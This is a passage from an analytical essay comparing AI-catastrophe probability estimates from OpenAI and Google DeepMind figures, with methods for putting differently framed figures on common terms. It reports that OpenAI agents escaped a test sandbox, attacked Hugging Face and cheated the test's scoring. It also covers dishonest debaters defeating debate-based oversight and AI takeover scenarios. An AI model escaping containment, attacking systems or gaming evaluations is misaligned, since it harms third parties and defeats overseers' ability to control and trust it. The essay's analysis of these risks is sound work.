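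He gave another example from OpenAI, where Beth Barnes, a researcher he had hired, ran debates between people about physics problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge did not know which was which. The dishonest debater could win with a complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. A company that tried to check superintelligent systems by having them argue against each other would face the same difficulty, and Irving said there is no good solution yet.

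The interviewer, Tom Reed, raised a more hopeful argument from Rohin Shah, Irving's former colleague at DeepMind. Shah argued that companies mostly train models on tasks that last a week or at most a month, too short for taking over the world to be a useful strategy, so models will not learn to attempt it. Irving called this "a completely wrong argument" because a plan that takes years may consist of steps that each take less than a week, including writing the plan. He allowed that models might turn out to be too poor at long-term planning to carry out such a plan, but he would count that as luck.

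The 50 percent can't be calculated from any of this, but someone who thinks the companies' plans might succeed, and who sees no strong argument that they will, could reasonably settle near the middle of the scale. His doubts also appear to predate his departures. In the interview, he recalled disagreeing with Dario Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behavior would carry over as models grew. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, so he doesn't see the condition attached to his 50 percent as remote.

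### Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai

Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. He announced the move on X on 12 September, the weekend after Coxon's resignation. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he wrote of a "terrifying chance that AI systems cause immense harm in the next five years". He said he did not know the exact probability, but thought it high enough to make this the most important problem in the world.

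That gives a time frame and a rough outcome, but no probability. "Immense harm" is much broader than extinction, and could describe a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals and power stations for weeks. The remark about importance doesn't give a probability either, because if the harm is large enough, a 3 or 60 percent chance of it could be the most important problem in the world. His career is perhaps better evidence of how seriously he takes the risk, since he says he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI to work on it.

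The Indian Express article about the two resignations also says that Coxon believed there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans. That figure is Hubinger's, and neither of the men who resigned gave it.

Chughtai was a research engineer on safety and alignment at Google DeepMind until July 2026. On Monday 14 September he wrote in a post that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent it might be running out, as Abraham and Kalia (2026) reported for Reuters. He describes a narrower outcome than Engels does. His claim is also weaker, since he says only that AI could kill everyone and, in the post as reported, gives no deadline.

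Wu (2026), in *AI may 'kill us all', says Google DeepMind researcher in exit post*, adds that Chughtai was extremely concerned by the technology's "default trajectory" but optimistic about the chances of finding a safe way through. Both remarks suggest that he thinks the danger depends on what companies and governments do. Wu's opening sentence strengthens Chughtai's warning by dropping his "might be" and saying that humanity "is running out of time", but softens it by replacing the death of everyone with "widespread harm".

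### Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates

Hinton, whose research on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, resigned from Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers of AI. He had worked at Google Brain, a separate research group that Google merged with DeepMind that spring. His figures therefore need their own label, as Amodei's do, and should not be grouped with those of former OpenAI or DeepMind staff.

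The press usually quotes him at 10 to 20 percent. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, describes this as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Axios's September article on the extinction debate also describes it as the chance of extinction, but without a time limit. Another Axios article from the same day, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), gives the range as his p(doom), a term that the article says some people use for the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control.

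In a question-and-answer session with METR, published as a video in June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was that the risk was above 50 percent. After taking other people's views into account, he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent.

Hinton gave both estimates sincerely. The higher figure reflects how the evidence looks to him, and the lower range adjusts for the opinions of informed people who disagree with him. That adjustment is sensible, and a government that wanted his best advice should probably use the lower range. However, averaging the lower range with other experts' estimates would count some of their opinions twice, because it already includes their influence.

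He has since given a third number. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) quotes him telling the writer Sebastian Mallaby that he puts the probability of extinction at 50 percent "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number". Here he chose the middle of the scale because he had no reason to prefer either side, whereas in 2024 he was reporting that a disaster seemed more likely than not. Reading the two figures as a small decline from "above 50" to 50 would therefore be a mistake.

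On 9 September 2026, the BBC program *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade. He called it "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He was approving somebody else's figure, and might have said the same about 5 percent or 30. Still, his answer fits poorly with a belief that a 10 to 20 percent risk is spread evenly over three decades, so he may expect most of the danger to come early, or have grown more worried.

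### Demis Hassabis and Lila Ibrahim

Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, has been more willing to describe his attitude than to estimate the odds of catastrophe. In the autumn of 2023 he said he was not in the "pessimistic" camp, according to Milmo's *Hope or horror?* (2023). Milmo saw a tension between that remark and Hassabis's signing of the statement about extinction risk five months earlier. The two are compatible, however, because the statement did not commit its signers to any particular probability.

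On the podcast *Hard Fork* in February 2024, he treated the risk as more than zero and "worth researching really carefully". Hardly anyone in this comparison would dispute that the risk is above zero.

His more recent statements are about timing and regulation. According to NDTV, by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, down from three to five. If he is right, any danger that begins with AGI would come sooner, leaving less time to prepare. But the forecast doesn't include a probability of catastrophe or show whether he thinks the risk has grown. He has also asked the US government to set up a standards body for the most advanced AI companies, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

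Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's first chief operating officer and now its chief AI readiness officer, explained more explicitly why she would not give a number. Royle asked her about the odds of human extinction for a *Fortune* article published on 6 August 2026. "It's not zero," she replied. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She attributed her caution to being an engineer.

Royle's introduction says Ibrahim is "revealing just how likely" she thinks the doomsday scenario is, but Ibrahim did not reveal this. The headline also pairs her "not zero" with a statement that she disagrees with Elon Musk's predictions. Musk has put the risk of catastrophe at around 20 percent, so a hurried reader might conclude that she thinks the risk is lower. In the article, though, she disputes his forecast that money won't matter by 2036 and does not comment on his estimate of the risk.

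Ibrahim said she did not think anyone could really predict what a future state looks like, and applied this to good outcomes as well as extinction. That makes her refusal to give a figure for extinction more credible, because an executive who refused but still predicted cures and abundance might just be avoiding a figure that would embarrass the company. She also said it would be irresponsible not to discuss existential risk and warned, without giving a probability, that doing nothing to reduce the dangers would lead "exactly where we don't want to go".

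Ibrahim and Engels, who posted the following month, both said they did not know the probability. Engels called the chance "terrifying" and Ibrahim called it "not zero". The different wording may reflect different beliefs, or it might reflect how a safety researcher and a company officer talk in public about the same uncertainty.

### Shane Legg's 5 to 50 percent

Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is now its chief AGI scientist. The encyclopedia table lists his estimate as about 5 to 50 percent, which looks like the widest and most candid range from anyone in the company's leadership. He gave it in the misdated 2011 interview, to someone who was emailing experts to ask how they saw the risks of AI.

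He was asked what probability he assigned to "negative/extremely negative consequences as a result of badly done AI". A note defined "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering, and expressed the question as the probability of these outcomes given badly done AI. The question did not specify a time frame.

Legg replied that the answer depended on definitions. He thought human extinction would probably happen eventually, and technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years. For the first, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate.

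Legg's well-known range covers extinction within about a year of human-level AI. It also seems to assume that people build the AI badly, because the interviewer's question included that condition, though Legg did not repeat it in his reply. Legg said his probability of extinction over a longer period would be higher. His probability without the assumption of bad design would presumably have been lower. The interview does not show which difference is larger.

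Legg also probably did not mean to give a range. He offered two very different numbers to show that he had no estimate, much as Hinton later offered 50 percent. A forecaster who writes "5 to 50 percent" usually means that the right figure lies somewhere in between. A list that turns Legg's reply into a range and Ibrahim's into "more than zero" makes him look much more worried than her, when both were saying that they would have to guess.

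Legg answered other questions in the interview more firmly. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. He thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do it efficiently. Barring war or other disaster, he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. These answers show that one of DeepMind's founders took extinction seriously from the company's earliest days, but his views may have changed by 2026, after fifteen years of research and new AI systems.

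### Sundar Pichai and the interviewer's 10 percent

Pichai is chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, which owns Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai whether he thought about the long-term threat from superintelligence, and what his p(doom) was. One online post about a search tool for AI podcasts attributes an estimate of about 10 percent to Pichai. The same post puts Kokotajlo's estimate at around 20 percent, far below the 70 percent he has given elsewhere, so it is not a reliable source for either man's estimate.

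Fridman told Pichai that his own p(doom) was about 10 percent, and the encyclopedia table correctly lists the figure under Fridman's name. iGotOffer's summary of the conversation, *Sundar Pichai, Google CEO, Warns of a “Fairly High Risk”*, also attributes it to Fridman. Someone who searched the transcript for a percentage could easily have assumed it was Pichai's.

Pichai gave no number for p(doom), but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*. He said he was still optimistic because he had faith that humanity would rise to meet the danger.

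In his reply, Pichai considers the risk from AI high if people do little about it, but he is hopeful about how things will turn out once they respond. iGotOffer's headline includes only the high risk. Christiano made the same distinction in 2023 and gave a number for each case, but Pichai gave none.

Altman and Pichai may have quite similar overall expectations, even though Altman said "very low" and Pichai said "pretty high". Altman was speaking of whether AI will wipe out humanity, while Pichai was describing the danger before humanity responds to it.

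### The Google statements in order of date

As before, "none" in the horizon or condition column means that the reported statement does not include one.

| Date | Speaker and job that day | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Probability or wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, then independent of Google | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Badly done AI, from the question | "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
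| Autumn 2023 | Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | None | None | None | Not in the "pessimistic" camp |
| February 2024 | Hassabis, same job | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None | None | More than zero; "worth researching really carefully" |
| June 2024 | Hinton, former Google researcher; listed separately | AI catastrophe, not further defined | None | None | Over 50% as his own impression; 10–20% after weighing others' views |
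| June 2025 | Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet | "P(doom)" | None | Before humanity responds | "Actually pretty high"; optimistic overall |
| Reported August 2026 | Hinton; listed separately | Extinction | Three decades | None | 10–20% |
| Reported August 2026 | Hinton; listed separately | Extinction | None | None | 50%, for lack of any way to estimate it |
| 6 August 2026 | Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer of Google DeepMind | Extinction | None | None | "It's not zero"; more would be "just me guessing" |
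| Summer 2026 | Turner, former safety researcher; leaver | "P(doom)" | Not in the headline | Not in the headline | 25% |
| Summer 2026, recalling late 2021 | Turner, same status | "Doom" | None | Somebody develops AGI | 80–85% |
| 9 September 2026 | Hinton; listed separately | Extinction | Ten years, from Hubinger's estimate | None | More than 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| 12 September 2026 | Engels, researcher at METR; leaver | Immense harm | Five years | None | "Terrifying chance"; exact probability unknown |
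| 14 September 2026 | Chughtai, former research engineer; leaver | AI kills everyone | None | None | "Has the potential" |
| 14 September 2026 | Turner, former safety researcher; leaver | AI takeover | None | None | Roughly one in three |
| Mid-October 2026 | Irving, chief scientist of Resolution; leaver from both companies | Existential catastrophe, not further defined | None | Somebody creates superintelligence | 50% |
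| 23 October 2026 | Turner, former safety researcher; leaver | AI kills humanity; one account adds the derailment of civilization | Ten years | Possibly no change of course; "It depends on what we do next" | One in three |

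## How to put differently framed figures on the same terms

Turner puts the probability of extinction within ten years at one in three. Irving's 50 percent has no deadline and applies only if somebody creates superintelligence. To compare the two, a reader has to change the outcome, horizon or condition of at least one. The arithmetic is easy, but almost every step needs a number the speaker did not give. The reader has to estimate that number, so the result should be a range and should not be quoted as the speaker's view.

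### Changing the outcome

Extinction is the narrowest outcome in the statements. It is one way for most people to die, which is one way for humanity to ruin its future irreversibly, and that in turn is one way for things to go "really, really badly", in Amodei's phrase. A person's probability can only fall or stay the same as the outcome narrows. To convert, one multiplies:

P(narrow outcome) = P(broad outcome) × P(narrow outcome, given the broad one)

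Christiano's estimates from April 2023 vary widely depending on the outcome. He gave a 46 percent chance of an irreversibly ruined future, more than four times his 11 percent for a takeover in which most people die. He also gave a 20 percent chance that most people die from any cause. Dividing 20 by 46 implies that, in his view, most people die in about 43 percent of ruined futures.

AI takeover does not fit neatly into this order. Half of Christiano's 22 percent for takeover covers cases where most people do not die within ten years of powerful AI, and 9 of his 20 percentage points for mass death involve no takeover. A takeover figure therefore cannot serve as an upper or lower limit on a figure for deaths. The collapse of civilization does not fit neatly either, because it could happen without extinction and, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, extinction could happen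 without a separate stage of collapse.

The conversion fails when it uses a ratio from another person's figures. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on the podcast *Doom Debates* in 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and his probability of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 percent, so extinction made up at least three-quarters of his total. A commenter under Christiano's post gave 60 percent for doom and 10 percent for extinction by 2050, a ratio of one-sixth. If a third person gave 50 percent for "doom", these ratios would put their probability of extinction anywhere from 8 percent to 38 percent or more. The ratios differ because people disagree about whether AI systems in control of the world would keep humans alive. Christiano thought they might, because they might care about humans a little.

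Probabilities of very broad outcomes cannot be converted. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a survey of AI experts in which the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population by the same year was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly. Either event could count as the "immense harm" that Engels fears.

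### Changing the horizon

To shorten or lengthen a horizon, one has to assume something about when the danger comes. The simplest assumption is that the risk is the same every year. If p(S) is the probability of catastrophe within S years, the chance of getting through those years safely is 1 − p(S). The chance of getting through T years is that number raised to the power T/S, so the risk over T years is:

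p(T) = 1 − (1 − p(S))^(T/S)

Turner's one in three risk over ten years leaves a two-thirds chance of survival. The chance of surviving five years is the square root of two-thirds, or about 0.82, so the five-year risk is about 18 percent. By the same formula, the 10 to 20 percent over thirty years that the press attributes to Hinton becomes about 3 to 7 percent over ten. Scaling the risk in proportion to time gives nearly the same answers for small probabilities but fails for large ones. Doubling a 70 percent risk over ten years would give 140 percent over twenty, while the formula gives 91 percent.

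The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent as a risk "this decade", but the article itself gives his period as the next decade. At a constant rate, more than 10 percent over ten years from September 2026 is more than about 4 percent by the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubles the near-term risk he described.

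The formula misleads if the risk is concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, as most of the speakers seem to believe. Two people might both think superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving within ten years and, if it does, a 55 percent chance of killing everyone almost at once. Both would say "one in three within ten years". If one puts the chance of arrival in the first five years at 10 percent and the other puts it at 50 percent, their five-year risks are about 6 and 28 percent, but the formula gives 18 percent for both. Without knowing when a speaker expects superintelligence, one can say only that the five-year figure lies between zero and the ten-year figure.

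The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the same outcome by three dates, which allows a rough test of the formula. The outcome is an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table compares the median expert's answers with what the formula predicts from the 2100 answer alone, counting from mid-2026 to the end of each target year.

| AI progress by 2030 | Figure | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
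|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Median expert | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid | Constant rate | 0.6% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Slow | Median expert | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Slow | Constant rate | 0.12% | 0.7% | 2% |

The formula is off by a factor of about one and a half each time. The experts expect more of the danger early than a constant rate implies if progress is rapid, and less before 2030 if it is slow. This is probably an easy test for the formula, because a panel's members expect powerful AI at different times and the median smooths out their differences. The estimates of a single person with a firm view of when it will arrive could be much further from a constant rate.

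### Removing a condition

The encyclopedia table makes Irving's 50 percent conditional on superintelligence, but other accounts omit the condition. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the figure as the risk of human extinction, with no time horizon. So does *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, which reports that he compared the risk to a coin toss in a video interview for the nonprofit Palisade Research. These accounts name a clearer outcome than the table does. But if the table is right to include the condition, 50 percent overstates his overall estimate unless he regards superintelligence as certain.

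To remove the condition, one needs the probability that superintelligence arrives by some year T:

P(catastrophe by T) ≥ P(superintelligence by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given superintelligence by T)

If superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving, and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is 50 percent, the two multiply to 30 percent. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is at least that high, because weaker AI might also cause one, for example by helping terrorists make a virus. If the chance of that in a world without superintelligence were 5 percent, the 40 percent chance of such a world would add 2 points, for a total of 32 percent.

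The 60 percent probability of arrival is an assumption for this example and did not come from Irving. An arrival probability of 20 percent would give 10 percent, and one of 90 percent would give 45 percent. Irving's figure also has no deadline for the catastrophe. If superintelligence arrived a month before T and the catastrophe came two years later, the catastrophe would count toward his figure but not toward the probability of a catastrophe by T. If T is soon, even 30 percent may therefore be too high.

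Arrival dates from surveys depend heavily on the question, so borrowing one doesn't solve the problem. In December 2024, AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. Asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the researchers gave 2098. Someone who needed the chance of powerful AI by 2050 would get more than half from the first answer and less than half from the second, even though the two events sound almost the same.

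Estimates that depend on how people behave can be converted the same way. Christiano's "coin flip" in 2026, treated here as 50 percent, applies only to the fastest and easiest path. If there is a 40 percent chance that developers take that path, it contributes 20 percentage points to the overall risk. The total would be 20 percent if the slower paths were safe, 32 percent if they carried a 20 percent risk, and 50 percent if they were just as dangerous. The same adjustment is needed for the figure from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

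The size of such effects varies from question to question, so no general factor can convert a probability given "on the present course" into an unconditional one. In 2023, Christiano's probability of takeover by AI that humans build was more than three times as high when he assumed no effort at prevention. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, assuming rapid progress multiplied the median expert's estimate of the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030.

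### One's own impression and other people's views

Hinton gave more than 50 percent as his own impression and 10 to 20 percent after taking others' views into account. Few speakers say which kind of figure they are giving, and the choice may change the number as much as estimating a different outcome would.

There is no agreed way to allow for other people's views. Suppose someone's own impression is 60 percent, and the people she respects average 5 percent. If she weights both equally, the ordinary average is 32.5 percent. Many forecasters prefer to average odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Her odds are 1.5 and the others' are about 0.053. The geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, is about 0.28, which corresponds to a probability of 22 percent.

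It is even harder to recover a speaker's own impression from a figure adjusted for other people's opinions, because one would need to know whose opinions the speaker considered and how much weight they got. A better approach is to compare impressions with impressions when speakers have labeled them, and otherwise to mark the type as unknown. A chief executive who hears from many experts may give a figure closer to their average than a researcher who reports only his own conclusion, even if the two have the same impression.

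### Reading "very low" and "not zero"

Some institutions have defined what their probability words mean. The table shows parts of two well-known scales, one that American intelligence agencies use in their assessments and one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

| Phrase | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | Not on the scale | 0–1% |
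| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Not on the scale |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

Altman's "very low" is on neither scale. The closest phrase is "very unlikely," which covers a 15 percent risk on the intelligence analysts' scale but not on the climate scientists'. Altman was also answering a reporter's question in passing and presumably hadn't consulted either scale.

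Even trained professionals disagree about what such words mean when nobody has defined them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences in IPCC reports conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50 percent than the IPCC's official definitions of its probability terms, even when they could look the definitions up. Someone who hears "very low" may therefore imagine a larger risk than the speaker meant.

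The meaning of "very low" also depends on the subject. Nobody would call a 5 percent chance that an airliner crashes "very low", and by that standard Altman's phrase suggests a chance of extinction far below 5 percent. But in a public debate in which others say 50 or 70 percent, 5 percent might well seem very low. It seems reasonable to treat 20 percent, the top of the more generous scale, as the ceiling and zero as the floor. Readers can then run a calculation with 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent to see whether the choice changes the result, though Altman gave none of these figures himself.

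Ibrahim's "not zero" sets no upper limit, so it can't be used in a calculation. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a more useful bound because it excludes the whole range that many people would call "very low".

Hinton's approval of Hubinger's figure does not set a lower or upper bound. He also told the BBC, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

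### Statements from before and after the summer of 2026

No formula can adjust a figure for its date, because there is no way to calculate how much a person has learned since giving it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. SMARTmania reports that they found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat it.

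Someone who already expected such behavior might not have changed their estimate, while someone who had thought AI systems would stay where their developers put them would have had good reason to raise theirs. A gap between a statement from May and one from September could therefore reflect the news rather than any difference between the speakers. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel finished answering on 10 June, so its figures describe expert opinion before the attack. Altman's "very low" came after the attack but about four weeks before the investigators published their findings.

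Estimates can also move quickly without any inside knowledge. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) explains why his figure had risen from 3.38 percent in just over a year. He is one blogger, and two decimal places suggest far more precision than anyone has on this subject, but the fivefold increase is as large as the effect of rapid progress on the expert panel's long-range figures.

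Two statements can be compared fairly only if both come from before July 2026 or both from after it, and the closer their dates the better. Comparing Christiano's 2023 probabilities with Altman's 2026 answer would mix differences between the two men with differences between the two periods.

### Measuring the difference that remains

Subtracting one probability from another treats a rise from 1 to 2 percent like a rise from 50 to 51, although the former doubles the risk and the latter hardly changes it. Dividing one by the other has the opposite fault, because 50 percent is then as far from 100 percent as 1 is from 2, even though the step from 50 to 100 turns a coin toss into a certainty. An odds ratio avoids both problems:

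Odds ratio = [p/(1 − p)] ÷ [q/(1 − q)]

A 50 percent probability has odds of 1 and a 20 percent probability has odds of 0.25, so the odds ratio between them is 4. The ratio is about 2 between 2 and 1 percent, and 1.04 between 51 and 50 percent.

When one of two estimates is only a bound, the odds ratio between them is also a bound. If "very low" means at most 20 percent, the odds for a 50 percent estimate are at least 4 times as high and could be thousands of times as high. This wide range is unavoidable because 1 percent and one in a million are only about a percentage point apart, but their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000. No ratio can be calculated for "not zero".

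### How much the question changes the answer

The adjustments so far assume that people have a probability in mind and that a careful question will bring it out. AI Impacts tested this in 2023 by sending a survey to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 2,778 responses. Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

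One version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause this, another added "within the next 100 years", and a third asked about human inability to control future AI systems. The median was 5 percent for both versions about AI advances and 10 percent for the version about control, as one can work out from AI Impacts' *FAQ* and the published results for the other two.

That order is illogical if the figures are taken literally. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Naming a cause may make the danger easier to picture. Adding the hundred-year limit barely changed the answers, as the median stayed the same and the mean fell only from 16.2 to 14.4 percent. Respondents may have expected nearly all the danger to fall within a century, or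 they may have paid little attention to the horizon. If Turner and others also give their general sense of the danger regardless of the period, the horizon formula adjusts their numbers for a distinction they didn't make.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports a median of 10 percent for the general question and a mean of 18.3 percent. The median doubled while the mean rose only about two points, probably because people like round numbers. When many answers are exactly 5 or 10 percent, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. For the same reason, the difference between the 2023 wordings may look larger than it was.

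Neither survey reliably shows what people inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind think. About 10 percent of those invited in 2024 replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 researchers. The team thinks the most advanced companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the venues it samples from.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts replies to a related worry, that alarmed people are more likely to take part, by noting that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. That is a good answer on who took part, but the question itself may still have suggested extinction to people who had never considered it. Portfolio mentions another survey of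 more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. This is compatible with high estimates of extinction risk, because a person can put extinction at 10 percent when asked and still worry more about something else.

The format of the answer may matter more than the wording of the question. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. People who answered in percentages gave a median answer of 5 percent. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 30 million, more than a million times lower.

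AI Impacts doubts that its own results suffer from this. It argues that someone who meant 0.0001 percent but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject also gave somewhat higher figures than others, though one would expect lower figures if reflection brought tiny probabilities to mind. And to AI Impacts' knowledge, nobody has observed the effect more than once. These are fair points about answers of 5 percent and above, but AI Impacts allows that many answers of 0 and 1 percent might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and an executive's "very low" may belong in that range. The examples of rare events may also have pulled the answers down, so the lower number isn't necessarily closer to what respondents believe.

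When several features of a question or its setting change at once, it's hard to tell which ones affected the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the general AI Impacts question before the discussion began. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, answered more than two years later, and saw an added phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded". The event's organizers name all these differences as likely reasons, but their data can't show how much each contributed. The circumstances in which a podcast guest and a chief executive stopped in the street by a reporter give their figures differ in at least as many ways.

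### Do the forecasts rest on any knowledge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", objected in September 2026, as they had at greater length in 2024, that such forecasts draw on no special knowledge. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no tested theory. Forecasts of it therefore rest on personal judgment, and nobody has shown that some people are good at judging events of this kind.

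Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, adds that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A probability of extinction is hard to test this way. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not refute Turner's one-in-three estimate, since he gave survival a two-in-three chance, and after extinction nobody would be left to check it.

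AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are probably unreliable but defends asking for them. It argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate or speed up a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. This is a reasonable defense of surveys, but it doesn't show that a person who trains language models can judge the fate of civilization better than a historian or a general. Staff at the companies have some special knowledge, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the long step from that knowledge to a percentage for extinction.

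A comparison of former staff with executives might seem to avoid the objection, because measuring the gap between two people's estimates doesn't require either to be right. If researchers who have left say 50 percent and their former bosses believe 2 percent, that gap is a fact about the people in charge of a dangerous technology, whatever the true risk.

The reply counters the charge of inaccuracy, but it depends on the stated numbers being reasonably stable. Christiano warned that his answers could range from 33 to 66 percent on different days, an odds ratio of about 4. A gap of that size between two people could therefore be no larger than the day-to-day variation in one careful person's answers. Changing the wording in the AI Impacts survey produced an odds ratio of about 2, and changing the format in Karger's experiment produced one of more than a million.

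The reply is strongest when both people gave percentages in answer to similar questions and the odds ratio between those percentages is well above 4. It is much weaker when one person gave a percentage and the other said "very low", because a different answer format might have changed the second person's figure by several orders of magnitude.

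## How large the gap is on matched terms

The closest comparison at Google DeepMind is between Turner's one in three and Ibrahim's "not zero", and at OpenAI it is between Kokotajlo's 70 percent and Altman's "very low". Only the former researcher in each pair gave a number, so the size of the gap depends on what the executive's words mean and can only be estimated as a range.

Irving and Christiano have each written a text that gives better inputs for this comparison. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. That sentence names extinction and states no condition, although his post on X less than two weeks later made the 50 percent conditional on superintelligence. Christiano's September statement, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), has no percentage in its main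 text, but a footnote puts the risk of irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three.

| Speaker and date | Input | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, October 2026 | One in three: extinction within ten years | Stated number |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50%: everyone dies | Stated number |
| Ibrahim, August 2026 | "Not zero": extinction | Bound with no ceiling |
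| Legg, May 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%": extinction within a year of human-level AI | Two stated numbers |
| Christiano, April 2023 | 20%: most people die within ten years of powerful AI | Stated number |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% in one year, 15% in three: irreversible loss of control | Stated numbers |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | 70%: catastrophe on the present course | Stated number |
| Altman, July 2026 | "Very low": AI wipes out humanity | Verbal phrase |

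### Turner and Irving beside Ibrahim

Turner and Ibrahim were both talking about extinction, and both spoke after the attack on Hugging Face. Hassabis's "more than zero" dates from February 2024 and concerned an undefined catastrophe, so it differs from their statements in both timing and outcome. Ibrahim is therefore the only Google DeepMind leader in the comparison, and she was giving her own view.

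Ibrahim set no deadline, while Turner's estimate covers ten years. The risk over all time can't be smaller than the risk over ten years, so whatever number "not zero" is taken to mean is the most her ten-year figure could be. The gap with Turner could therefore be slightly wider than the arithmetic suggests. Irving gives no deadline either. He writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later, so his time frame matches Ibrahim's better than Turner's does.

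The table shows the gap for several readings of "not zero". None of the percentages in the first column comes from Ibrahim.

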